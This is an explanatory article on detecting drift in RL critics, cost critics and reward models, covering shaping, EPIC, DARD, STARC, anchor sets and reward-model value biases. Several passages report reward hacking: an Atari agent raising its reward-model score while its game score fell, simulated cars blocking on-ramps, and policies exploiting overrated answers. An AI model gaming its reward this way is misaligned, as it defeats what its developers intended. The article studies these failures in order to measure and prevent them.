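# Measuring drift in critics, cost critics and reward models during training

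## What critics, cost critics and reward models do, and what it means for one to drift

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called an agent, to make a series of decisions that collects as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, such as the score in a video game. Most tasks have no score, and even in a game the agent needs a forecast of how much reward a move will bring later. Neural networks can provide both the score and the forecast. A critic forecasts future reward. A cost critic forecasts future cost, such as safety violations, which has to stay under a limit. A reward model scores an outcome or a written answer in place of a human judge. All three are objective-bearing components, which are learned parts of a system whose outputs set what it pursues or avoids.

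These components are learned, so they change during training. Much of the change is improvement, since a new critic starts from random weights and its first predictions are useless. But some of it can leave the system optimizing for something its designers didn't choose, and a training chart may look much the same whether the change is good or bad.

### A corridor with one reward

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent moves up or down a corridor of five squares. The top and bottom squares end the run. The three squares between them are numbered 1 to 3 from the top. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

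A policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions. In this example, it might be "always go down" or "toss a coin". The return is the total discounted reward from a run. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts in square 1 and always goes down collects 0, 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.81.

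The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Under "always go down", the three squares have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. Going up from square 2 wastes a step and puts the agent in square 1, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, compared with 0.9 for going down.

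A critic is a network that estimates V or Q. A table can hold these values when there are few states, but a network is used when there are too many to list. In actor-critic methods, training makes the policy (the "actor") more likely to take actions that the critic rates above the average for that state and less likely to take those it rates below, so the critic's errors directly affect the policy's behaviour.

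### How a critic learns from its own predictions

The simple way to train a critic is to run the policy to the end, add up the discounted rewards, and nudge the estimate towards the total. This is Monte Carlo estimation. It is honest but noisy, and nothing can be learned until the run is over. Most critics use temporal-difference learning instead, which makes a correction after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

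Here s′ is the next state and η is the step size. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which combines one real reward with the critic's estimate for the next state.

In the corridor, suppose the policy is "always go down", every estimate starts at 0 and η is 1. On the first run, only square 3's estimate changes, from 0 to 1. On the second run, square 2's estimate becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, square 1's estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The target for square 1 was 0 on the first two runs and 0.81 on the third, even though the policy and the reward stayed the same.

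When a table stores the critic's values, this settles down. In a neural network, one set of weights produces both the estimate and its target, so the network is, in Murphy's phrase, "chasing its own tail". Baird's counterexample is a standard warning of how bad this can get. It has seven states and no reward, so the correct value of every state is zero, and the critic could represent that exactly by setting its weights to zero. But when the critic learns by temporal differences on data from a different policy than the one it is evaluating, its weights grow without bound, even though the correct values never change. With data from the policy being evaluated, a linear critic like this one provably converges to a good approximation.

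### Cost critics

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual form of a safety limit. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to maximise expected return subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) is the expected discounted cost under policy π and d is the limit. A cost critic estimates that future cost, and it learns the same way as an ordinary critic, with cost in place of reward.

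Suppose square 2 has a wet floor, each entry into it has a cost of 1, and the agent starts in square 1. Always going down has a return of 0.81 and a cost of 1. If the cost limit d is 0.5, the best policy within it goes down half the time and leaves by the top the other half, for a cost of 0.5 and a return of about 0.41.

Two main kinds of methods hold the agent to the limit. Primal-dual methods multiply cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and raise the weight for as long as the agent is over the limit. Trust-region methods keep each policy update small and bound how far it can break the constraint. Both depend on the cost critic. If the critic estimated the cost of the crossing at 0.6 instead of 1, the agent could go down five times in six and still appear to be at the limit, while its true expected cost was 0.83. Gao and colleagues trace much of the constraint violation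 during training to such underestimates.

### Reward models

A reward model learns from many human choices between answers, so it can be trained for tasks like writing a good email, for which nobody has a formula. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), Zeng, Viano and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model how to answer a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the other advises saying "you were busy". A person can say which answer is better but may not be able to say by how much.

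The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ). If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person picks the first. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they don't, and training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the loss. Zeng and colleagues note that the data do not generally determine a unique reward function. This is why some changes in a reward model's scores leave its objective unchanged.

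Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying far from a reference copy of itself. One common algorithm for this, PPO (proximal policy optimization), also trains a critic to forecast the final score as the answer grows word by word. The reward model and the critic each carry an objective, and the critic takes its objective from the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers learn this reward from preferences and control it, whereas in a setting like the corridor the environment fixes the reward.

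### Why they cannot stay as they are

The values a critic should predict depend on the policy. If the corridor agent tosses a coin at every square, the three squares are worth about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. Once it has learned to go down every time, they are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The reward at the bottom is still 1, but a critic that was perfect for the coin-tossing policy now predicts values that are much too low.

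The correct score for an answer, by contrast, shouldn't depend on who wrote it, and the standard pipeline fits the reward model once before optimising the policy against it. But the policy then produces answers unlike any the labellers compared. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real game score fell sharply. The paper recommends continuing to collect feedback and retraining the reward model alongside the agent so that people can correct the loopholes the agent finds, though each round of retraining can also change the objective.

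A moving target is not a fault in itself. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that ordinary gradient descent amounts to minimising a different objective at each step, which is not generally taken as a sign of instability.

### Designs that slow a component down

Some designs give one component a smaller learning rate than the rest to try to keep it nearly still. They draw on the theory of two-timescale learning. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that in this kind of learning, one process adapts so much faster than another that it is always close to its best response to the slower one.

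In the standard actor-critic method, the critic learns faster than the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the convergence proof needs a critic that has roughly caught up with the policy before the policy changes again. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the order and proves convergence for a critic that learns more slowly than the policy. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) describes such a critic as "quasi-static" relative to the policy. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) extends the scheme to problems with cost limits, using three learning speeds.

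Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, has a similar arrangement. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) and *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) both update the reward slowly and the policy fast. LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous agents, as described in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), goes furthest, with a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that training cannot change and a trainable critic that predicts that cost's future values.

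A low learning rate limits how fast a component changes, but the component can still drift far over a long run. Many critics learn from a target network, a slowly updated copy of themselves that might keep 99.9% of its old weights at each step and take 0.1% from the live network. The original weights make up 37% of the copy after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. "Quasi-static" describes the component relative to the policy over a short stretch of training, so a designer who wants the objective to stay fixed over a whole run still needs a way to check that it did. This applies to the trainable critic in LeCun's scheme too, because only the intrinsic cost is fixed by construction.

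### Three changes that look alike on a chart

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) lists three things that keep changing in reinforcement learning even when the environment doesn't: the states the agent visits, the true value function, and the targets that the critic computes from its own estimates. These correspond closely to three explanations for a rising line on a training chart, such as one that plots the critic's average prediction over each batch of data from the corridor.

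A critic's average output may rise only because its inputs have changed. Suppose a frozen critic assigns values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 to squares 1, 2 and 3. If the agent makes eight in ten of its visits to square 1 and one in ten to each of the others, the average is 0.84. If it later visits all three equally often, the average rises to 0.90.

The parameters may have changed in a way that changes the outputs for the same square. Training on square 3 can shift the estimate for square 1, because both estimates depend on the same weights. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) calls this side effect churn when a single update changes the outputs for inputs outside the training batch. Parameters can also change without affecting any outputs, for instance if two hidden units swap places.

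Or the correct answer may have changed, as when the coin-tosser learns to go down. A critic that keeps up with the change will show a rising line. One that doesn't will show a flat line, which looks reassuring even though the critic's error at square 1 grows from 0 to 0.64.

The same explanations apply to a reward model. Its average score can rise because the policy now writes different answers, because someone retrained the reward model, or because the people whose judgement it models changed their standards. The last cause should be rare, but Leike and colleagues cite evidence that people who reward an agent directly often adjust their rewards to its current behaviour. In a real run all three usually happen together, and measuring the effect of each one requires holding the other two fixed.

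### Drift, refinement and objective change

Drift is any lasting change in a component's outputs on the same inputs, whether the change is good or bad. Changes that come only from new inputs are not drift. Refinement is drift that brings the component closer to the objective it was meant to represent. Objective change is drift that makes the component favour different behaviour from what it was meant to favour.

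The size of a drift is a poor guide to its kind. When the critic's estimate for square 1 rises from 0.17 to 0.81 as it tracks an improving policy, the drift is large but is pure refinement. If the critic's value for going up from square 2 rises by only 0.18, from 0.73 to 0.91, it passes the 0.9 for going down. A previously perfect agent that follows the critic will then move back and forth between squares 2 and 1, never reach the reward, and earn nothing. The definition applies whether the drift came from noise, bad data or a bug.

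A good fit to current data doesn't guarantee that a component will do well on other inputs. Igl and colleagues trained an image classifier for 2,500 passes over its data, altering the data during the first 1,000. In two of their three variants, they used wrong labels meant to resemble a critic's errors. After the remaining 1,500 passes on clean data, accuracy on the training images had almost fully recovered, but accuracy on unseen images stayed significantly lower. Although the experiment used a classifier rather than a critic, the result is a good reason to test a component on inputs it isn't currently training on.

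A component's own outputs are enough to show that it has drifted, but deciding whether the drift is refinement or objective change requires comparing the component with something outside it. Researchers have used several such comparisons. Earlier versions of the same component are the easiest to use. They need no labels and show how much the component has changed, but an earlier version may itself have been wrong. Critics can be compared with real returns, which researchers get by running the policy many times and averaging the results. These returns are the quantity a critic is supposed to predict, and they change with the policy as they should. They are of little use for a reward model on a task that has no true score. Researchers can instead compare that model with human labels kept out of training, but these cover only the kinds of answer somebody thought to collect.

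The last measure is the behaviour of policies trained on the component, which is how the Atari experiment revealed the problem with its frozen reward model. It is the most direct of the four measures, but it is expensive because every version needs a full training run. It is also confounded, because an agent that explores too little or stops learning too early can behave badly even with a sound reward model. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap.

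## When two sets of scores express the same objective

The easiest way to look for drift is to score the same inputs at two checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network, and subtract, but the result can mislead. Suppose checkpoint A of a reward model scores three answers to a question 1, 2 and 4, checkpoint B scores them 3, 5 and 9, and checkpoint C scores them 1, 4 and 2. Every score in B is double the score in A, plus 1, so the answers keep their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. C swaps the two best answers, so a policy trained on it will prefer a different answer from one trained on A. Yet B's scores differ from A's by 3.33 on average and C's by only 1.33, which makes B seem to have drifted further.

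Two sets of scores can rank answers in the same order and still express different objectives. Suppose one action always leads to the second answer, and another leads to the first or the third with equal probability. With A's scores, the gamble averages 2.5 and the certain action scores 2. Scores of 1, 3 and 4 keep the same order, but the certain action now scores 3 while the gamble still averages 2.5. When outcomes are uncertain, two sets of scores for final outcomes express the same objective only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

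### Potential shaping

Tasks with many steps allow one more harmless change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the best policies stay the same under any new reward of the form

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, gives each state a number. This is potential shaping. In the corridor, take potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for squares 1 to 3, and 0 for the two ends. Entering the bottom square used to earn 1 and now earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The other downward moves also earn 0. Moving up costs 0.171 from square 2 and 0.19 from square 3, and leaving by the top costs 0.81. A reward for reaching the goal has turned into a set of fines for going the wrong way, and hardly a number is the same.

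The best policy stays the same because the added terms cancel over a run. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. From square 1, every policy's return falls by 0.81. Always going down now earns 0 and leaving at once by the top earns −0.81, so going down is still better by 0.81. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

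The argument assumes that the runs start in the same place. Shaping is therefore harmless for choosing actions, but it can mislead when comparing runs that start in different places. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that for runs with different distributions of starting states, some potential reverses the preference between them. For example, a run down from square 3 is originally worth 1, more than the 0.81 for a run from square 1. If square 3 had a potential of 1.5, its run would be worth −0.5 after shaping, less than the 0 for the run from square 1.

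### The EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turned this theory into a measurement, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC distance. It starts by removing any shaping from both reward functions, a step known as canonicalisation:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

E is the average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. The averages estimate the potentials of s and s′ from the rewards and cancel them out. We can check this with a reward function that consists only of the shaping above, averaging over the three numbered squares. The move from square 2 to square 1 has a reward of −0.171. The three averages add 0.0027, 0.087 and 0.0813, for a total of 0.171, so the canonical reward is 0.

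EPIC then draws a sample of transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution", computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, and converts it into a distance:

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Adding a constant to a set of scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change their correlation with another set. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Answers to a single question have no next state, so there is no shaping to remove and the formula applies directly to the three checkpoints. A and B have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. A and C have a correlation of 1/7 and a distance of 0.65, close to the 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards. The scores 1, 3 and 4, which kept A's order but changed the choice about the gamble, are at a distance of 0.19 from A.

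EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, so adding the distances between successive checkpoints gives an upper limit on the total drift. If ten successive updates each move a reward model by 0.02, the total distance is at most 0.2. Because it can reach 0.2, a series of small steps doesn't prove that the objective has stayed the same.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, the return an agent loses under one reward by following the policy that is best for the other:

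regret under R₁ ≤ 16 K ‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the rewards, and K depends on coverage. If an optimal policy makes some transition 50 times as often as the coverage distribution does, K is at least 50. The bound shows that regret goes to 0 as the distance does, but it is too loose to predict regret from a distance of 0.05. With γ at 0.9 and K at its minimum of 1, a distance of 0.01 only guarantees that regret is below 1.6 times the size of the rewards.

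### Transitions that never happen

The averages in the corridor calculation included a jump from square 1 to square 3, which the agent cannot make. A hand-written reward function may have a sensible value for such a jump, but a learned one has not been trained on anything like it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for that transition is likely to be arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in its averages.

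Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

In DARD, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Only the last term can still pair a state with one that can't follow it, and the two are usually close together. In simulated multi-agent navigation and robot arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. However, DARD needs a model of the environment, either supplied or learned, and it lacks EPIC's robustness to changes in how the environment works.

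In a 10-by-10 grid there are 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves, and some of those may be missing from the data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) tests how missing transitions affect EPIC, using an eight-state example where canonicalisation should give the same value every time. Over 1,000 simulations with random potentials, the standard deviation of EPIC's result was 0 with every transition sampled, 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. EPIC divides by the number of transitions expected under full coverage, so the shaping no longer cancels when many are missing.

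SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) averages over the states that follow one another in the data. This alone would leave some shaping behind, so the formula adds four more averages to cancel it. SRRD gave steadier results than EPIC in an eight-state example, and it was better at grouping rewards from the same agent in tests ranging from grid worlds to the video game StarCraft II. The proof of its robustness assumes that few transitions to natural next states are missing, so SRRD reduces the need for data but does not remove it.

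### STARC and worst-case regret

EPIC and DARD both leave in place a difference that no policy can notice. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chances. A reward of 1 in either case has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that removes this difference along with shaping and scale. One member of the family uses the canonical form

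c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy and the reward R. This is how much better an action is than the fixed policy's average choice. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. It also has a firm link to regret. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two rewards, and suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under J₂. Then

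J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

for some constant U, where d is the distance. The loss is a share of everything there was to win or lose. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a constant L times the same quantity. So a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to a constant factor. EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its own guarantee compares the loss with the size of the reward numbers, which can be huge even when very little return is at stake.

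This works because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each transition's reward is weighted by how often the policy makes that transition, with later ones discounted. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of possible frequencies, and the regret from optimising the wrong one depends on the angle between its direction and the right one's. The Pearson distance is the sine of half that angle. In the three-answer example, the angle is 0° between A and B and 82° between A and C.

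Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the canonical form above. Measuring size differently raised STARC's figure to 0.873, while a poor choice of measure cut EPIC's to 0.052. Distances were harder to estimate for a simulated robot arm. The estimate for a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the correct distance was 0 and the maximum was 2. The estimates for a random reward and the opposite reward were 1.38 and 1.71, so the estimates were in the right order despite being inaccurate. Tracking drift this way therefore requires a baseline, such as the distance between a checkpoint and a deliberately shaped copy of itself.

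STARC also requires training a value function for each reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, since the point of comparing rewards directly is to avoid such training.

### Harmless for what?

Equivalence of optimal policies is only one standard, and many components need a stricter one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that even unlimited data usually fit more than one reward function, so the reward is only partially identifiable. It also shows that certain differences between reward functions don't affect the result, depending on what the reward is used for. Drift among functions that fit the data is harmless if it doesn't affect the result of that use.

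Unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete runs determine the reward, except on unreachable transitions and up to shaping by a potential that is equal at every starting state. They also determine the reward's scale, because the share of people who choose the better run depends on how much better it is. If labellers never made mistakes, their choices would give only the order of the runs.

Scale matters as soon as training includes a KL penalty, the usual way to keep a language model close to its reference copy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that is best under such a penalty:

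π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the reference policy, β the weight of the penalty and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference policy gives our three answers equal probability and β is 1, the best answer gets e⁴ / (e¹ + e² + e⁴), or about 84%, under A's scores and about 98% under B's, even though the distance between A and B is 0. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can undo it by setting β to 2. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that the weight is often adjusted during training to hold the divergence near a target. This adjustment would also cancel a uniform change of scale.

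An added constant still drops out, as it did from the Bradley-Terry loss, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that reward models that differ only in this way have the same best policy under the penalty. Pooling scores from many prompts can therefore show drift when the objective hasn't changed. Suppose A's scores are 1, 2 and 4 on each of two prompts, and a retrained model adds 10 to every score on the second. The objective is the same, but the correlation over all six scores is only 0.24 and the Pearson distance is 0.62, almost as large as the distance between A and C. Subtracting each prompt's average score first brings the distance back to 0. The offset does matter if the developer uses the scores to compare answers to different prompts, for instance to pick the best thousand answers in a dataset.

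Rescaling or shaping a cost critic's scores can change which policies appear to meet a fixed limit. In the corridor with the wet floor, a cost critic that halves every cost has a correlation of 1 with the truth, so its distance is 0, but it estimates the cost of always going down as exactly the limit when the true cost is twice that. Shaping with a potential of 0.5 at the starting square also lowers every policy's apparent cost, by 0.5. In general, scaling by λ and shaping by Φ turn a true cost J into λJ − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and this equals J for every policy only if λ is 1 and Φ(s₀) is 0. A correlation-based distance can therefore miss the underestimates that make a cost critic dangerous.

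### The reward a critic implies

Comparing a critic's outputs directly across checkpoints mixes up a new policy with a new objective. The Bellman equation offers a way to separate the two. It states that the value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging it gives the reward that a critic implies:

R̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(S′)]

V(S′) is the average of the critic's action values in the next state, weighted by how often the current policy takes each action there. If the critic is exact, R̂ is the true expected reward for any policy. In their work on identifiability, Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result that the Q-function of any policy determines the reward, except for how that reward is divided among the possible next states.

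In the corridor, the value of going down from square 2 is 0.60 for the coin-tossing policy and 0.9 for the policy that always goes down. The implied reward is 0 in both cases (0.60 − 0.9 × 0.67 and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1), so this change of 0.30 is refinement. In the faulty critic, the value of going up from square 2 rose by only 0.18, from 0.73 to 0.91, but the implied reward for that move rose from 0 to 0.18 even though the move earns no reward.

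The test requires action values. A critic that outputs only V lets us recover only the average reward over the policy's actions, which changes with the policy. At square 3, that average is 0.5 for the coin-tosser and 1 for the agent that always goes down. If a critic was trained with a bonus for varied behaviour, the equation must include that bonus.

Some critic errors cancel in the implied reward. If a critic is too high by f(s) for every action in state s, its implied reward changes by f(s) − γ E[f(S′)], which is potential shaping with Φ = −f. The error does not affect the ranking of actions in each state, and canonicalising the implied rewards removes the change. Similarly, Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial action values come from a potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards.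 The cancellation is a weakness for a cost critic, because an error of 10 in every state changes the implied cost by only 0.1 when γ is 0.99.

Small random errors in the critic can cause large errors in the implied reward. With γ at 0.99 and a reward of about 1 per step, values are around 100, so a 1% error in the critic is as large as the reward for one step. Where the true reward is known, the gap between it and the implied reward is the average temporal-difference error, which most training code already computes. The implied reward gives additional information when comparing checkpoints, or when making the comparison on states and actions outside the training batch. In those cases, it has to be averaged over many transitions before a change in it means much.

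### A small average error can still ruin a policy

Every distance in practical use is an average over some set of inputs, and optimisation changes which inputs matter. For example, a reward model might score every answer correctly except one useless answer, which should get 0 but gets 2. If the true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the current policy writes the useless answer once in 10,000 times, the average error is 0.0002, the correlation with the true scores is 0.998 and the Pearson distance is 0.03. A policy trained to maximise the model's score with no penalty will write the useless answer every time and get a true score of 0, the worst possible. The EPIC bound still holds, but K is 10,000 in this case, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

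*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this pattern in five environments. In each, the training reward correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of a sensible base policy, but optimising it without restraint made the true reward worse than the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys until the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. In a language-model experiment that used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, that score fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

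They also prove how much optimisation a given correlation r can support. The true reward is certain to improve if the gain in the proxy, measured in standard deviations, exceeds

√( (1 − r²) χ² )

where χ² is a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Always writing the useless answer raises the score by 5.2 standard deviations. The theorem requires 6.9, so it gives no assurance, and rightly.

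A KL penalty helps in this example, but how much depends on the scale of the scores. With β at 1, the policy writes the useless answer about 0.04% of the time. If drift multiplies every score by 10 and β stays the same, the policy writes it 96% of the time. The Pearson distance between the two versions of the reward model is 0.

Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty cannot be relied on for some kinds of error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that extremely large ones are not very rare, a policy can raise its average score without limit by producing a few vastly overrated answers, while staying almost identical to the reference policy and doing no better by the true standard. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty steadily improves the answers. The two open reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed.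 If a policy used the highest-scoring text found by an automated search 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only 0.026, and its divergence from the reference policy would increase greatly. This is somewhat reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

The correlation doesn't measure agreement on inputs that the base policy never produces. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train policies against the worst reward function consistent with a given correlation, and find that the worst case on such inputs can be arbitrarily bad. The scores from two checkpoints can therefore agree perfectly on every collected answer, and policies trained on them can still behave quite differently.

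## Scoring the same inputs at every checkpoint

The easiest way to start looking for drift is to score the same inputs at every checkpoint. A developer chooses these inputs once, usually calling them an anchor set, and keeps them out of training. For a reward model, the anchors are prompts paired with answers, and for a critic they are states or state-action pairs. Since the inputs never change, the scores can change only if the critic or reward model does. Checkpoints that agree on the anchor set may still disagree on other inputs.

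Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used this method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) to follow a network that learned to play seven video games. The game score was a noisy measure of progress, because a small change in the weights can lead the agent into very different states. Before training, they collected a fixed set of states by running a random policy. They then tracked the network's highest action value in each state, averaged across the set. This average rose much more smoothly than the game score, which was good evidence that training was stable. It was weaker evidence that the values were right, because the average would also rise smoothly if the critic overestimated more and more.

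Anchors can carry human labels. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies companies that use one language model, the judge, to score another's answers. If the average score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell which, Li has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. A worse product can't affect those scores, so a change in them suggests that the judge has changed.

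### Mean, spread and order

Suppose a reward model scores four one-word answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?" at two checkpoints.

| Answer | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | 5 |
| family | 3 | 2.5 |
| freedom | 2 | 4.5 |
| success | 1 | 2 |

The mean rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rises from 1.12 to 1.27. Both can change without any change in what the model favours, so it helps to look at the order as well. Four answers make six pairs. Five pairs keep their order, and one (family and freedom) flips. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total:

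τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Tau is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that flipped is (1 − τ) / 2, which is one in six here. A tau of 0.9 means one pair in twenty flipped.

The mean score can stay almost the same while many individual scores change. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, the average correctness score moved by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet 30% of about 1,500 answers got a different score. Some of these changes may be noise, since a language model can score the same answer differently if asked twice. Scoring the anchors twice with the same version would show how much the scores vary from noise alone.

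Tau's own weakness is that it counts every pair equally. In the example, tau would be 0.67 whether only the top two answers had swapped or only the bottom two, but a policy trained to find the highest score would change its answer only if the top two had. It therefore helps to check which items moved as well as how many. Tau also ignores the gaps between scores, which matter when outcomes are uncertain.

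### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

A reward model can score any text, so any choice of anchors looks arbitrary. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this problem by asking for a one-word answer and scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Their method, exhaustive token search, pairs a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with each token in turn, then sorts the tokens by score. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model from Meta's Llama 3 family and 256,000 for one from Google's Gemma 2 family.

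They applied the search to ten open reward models. The average score ranged from about −30 in one model to 17 in another, so they compared the models' rankings instead of their scores, using Kendall's tau. Every pair of models had a positive correlation, but some pairs agreed much more than others. Two models from the same developer had different top results, "LOVE" and "freedom".

Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, the base model, on human preferences. The "LOVE" model started from Gemma and the "freedom" model from Llama. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the base model explained the difference and whether preference training would remove it.

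To measure the difference, the researchers used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Many entries are stems, which the researchers completed by hand because an automatic search would have counted "winter" as a form of "win". The resulting list had 963 words.

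They then trained two reward models, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and the same set of about 77,000 human preferences from the Skywork collection. Each model made two passes through the data, in 9,578 steps of 16 comparisons each. They saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps, ran the full token search on each one, and compared the ranks of the dictionary words that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

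### A gap that narrows but doesn't close

At every checkpoint, the Llama reward model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma model did, and the Gemma model ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. It stabilised about a third of the way through training but did not close.

The words whose scores changed most show the two models converging. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers". The Llama model raised its scores for "compromises", "marriages" and "families", and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

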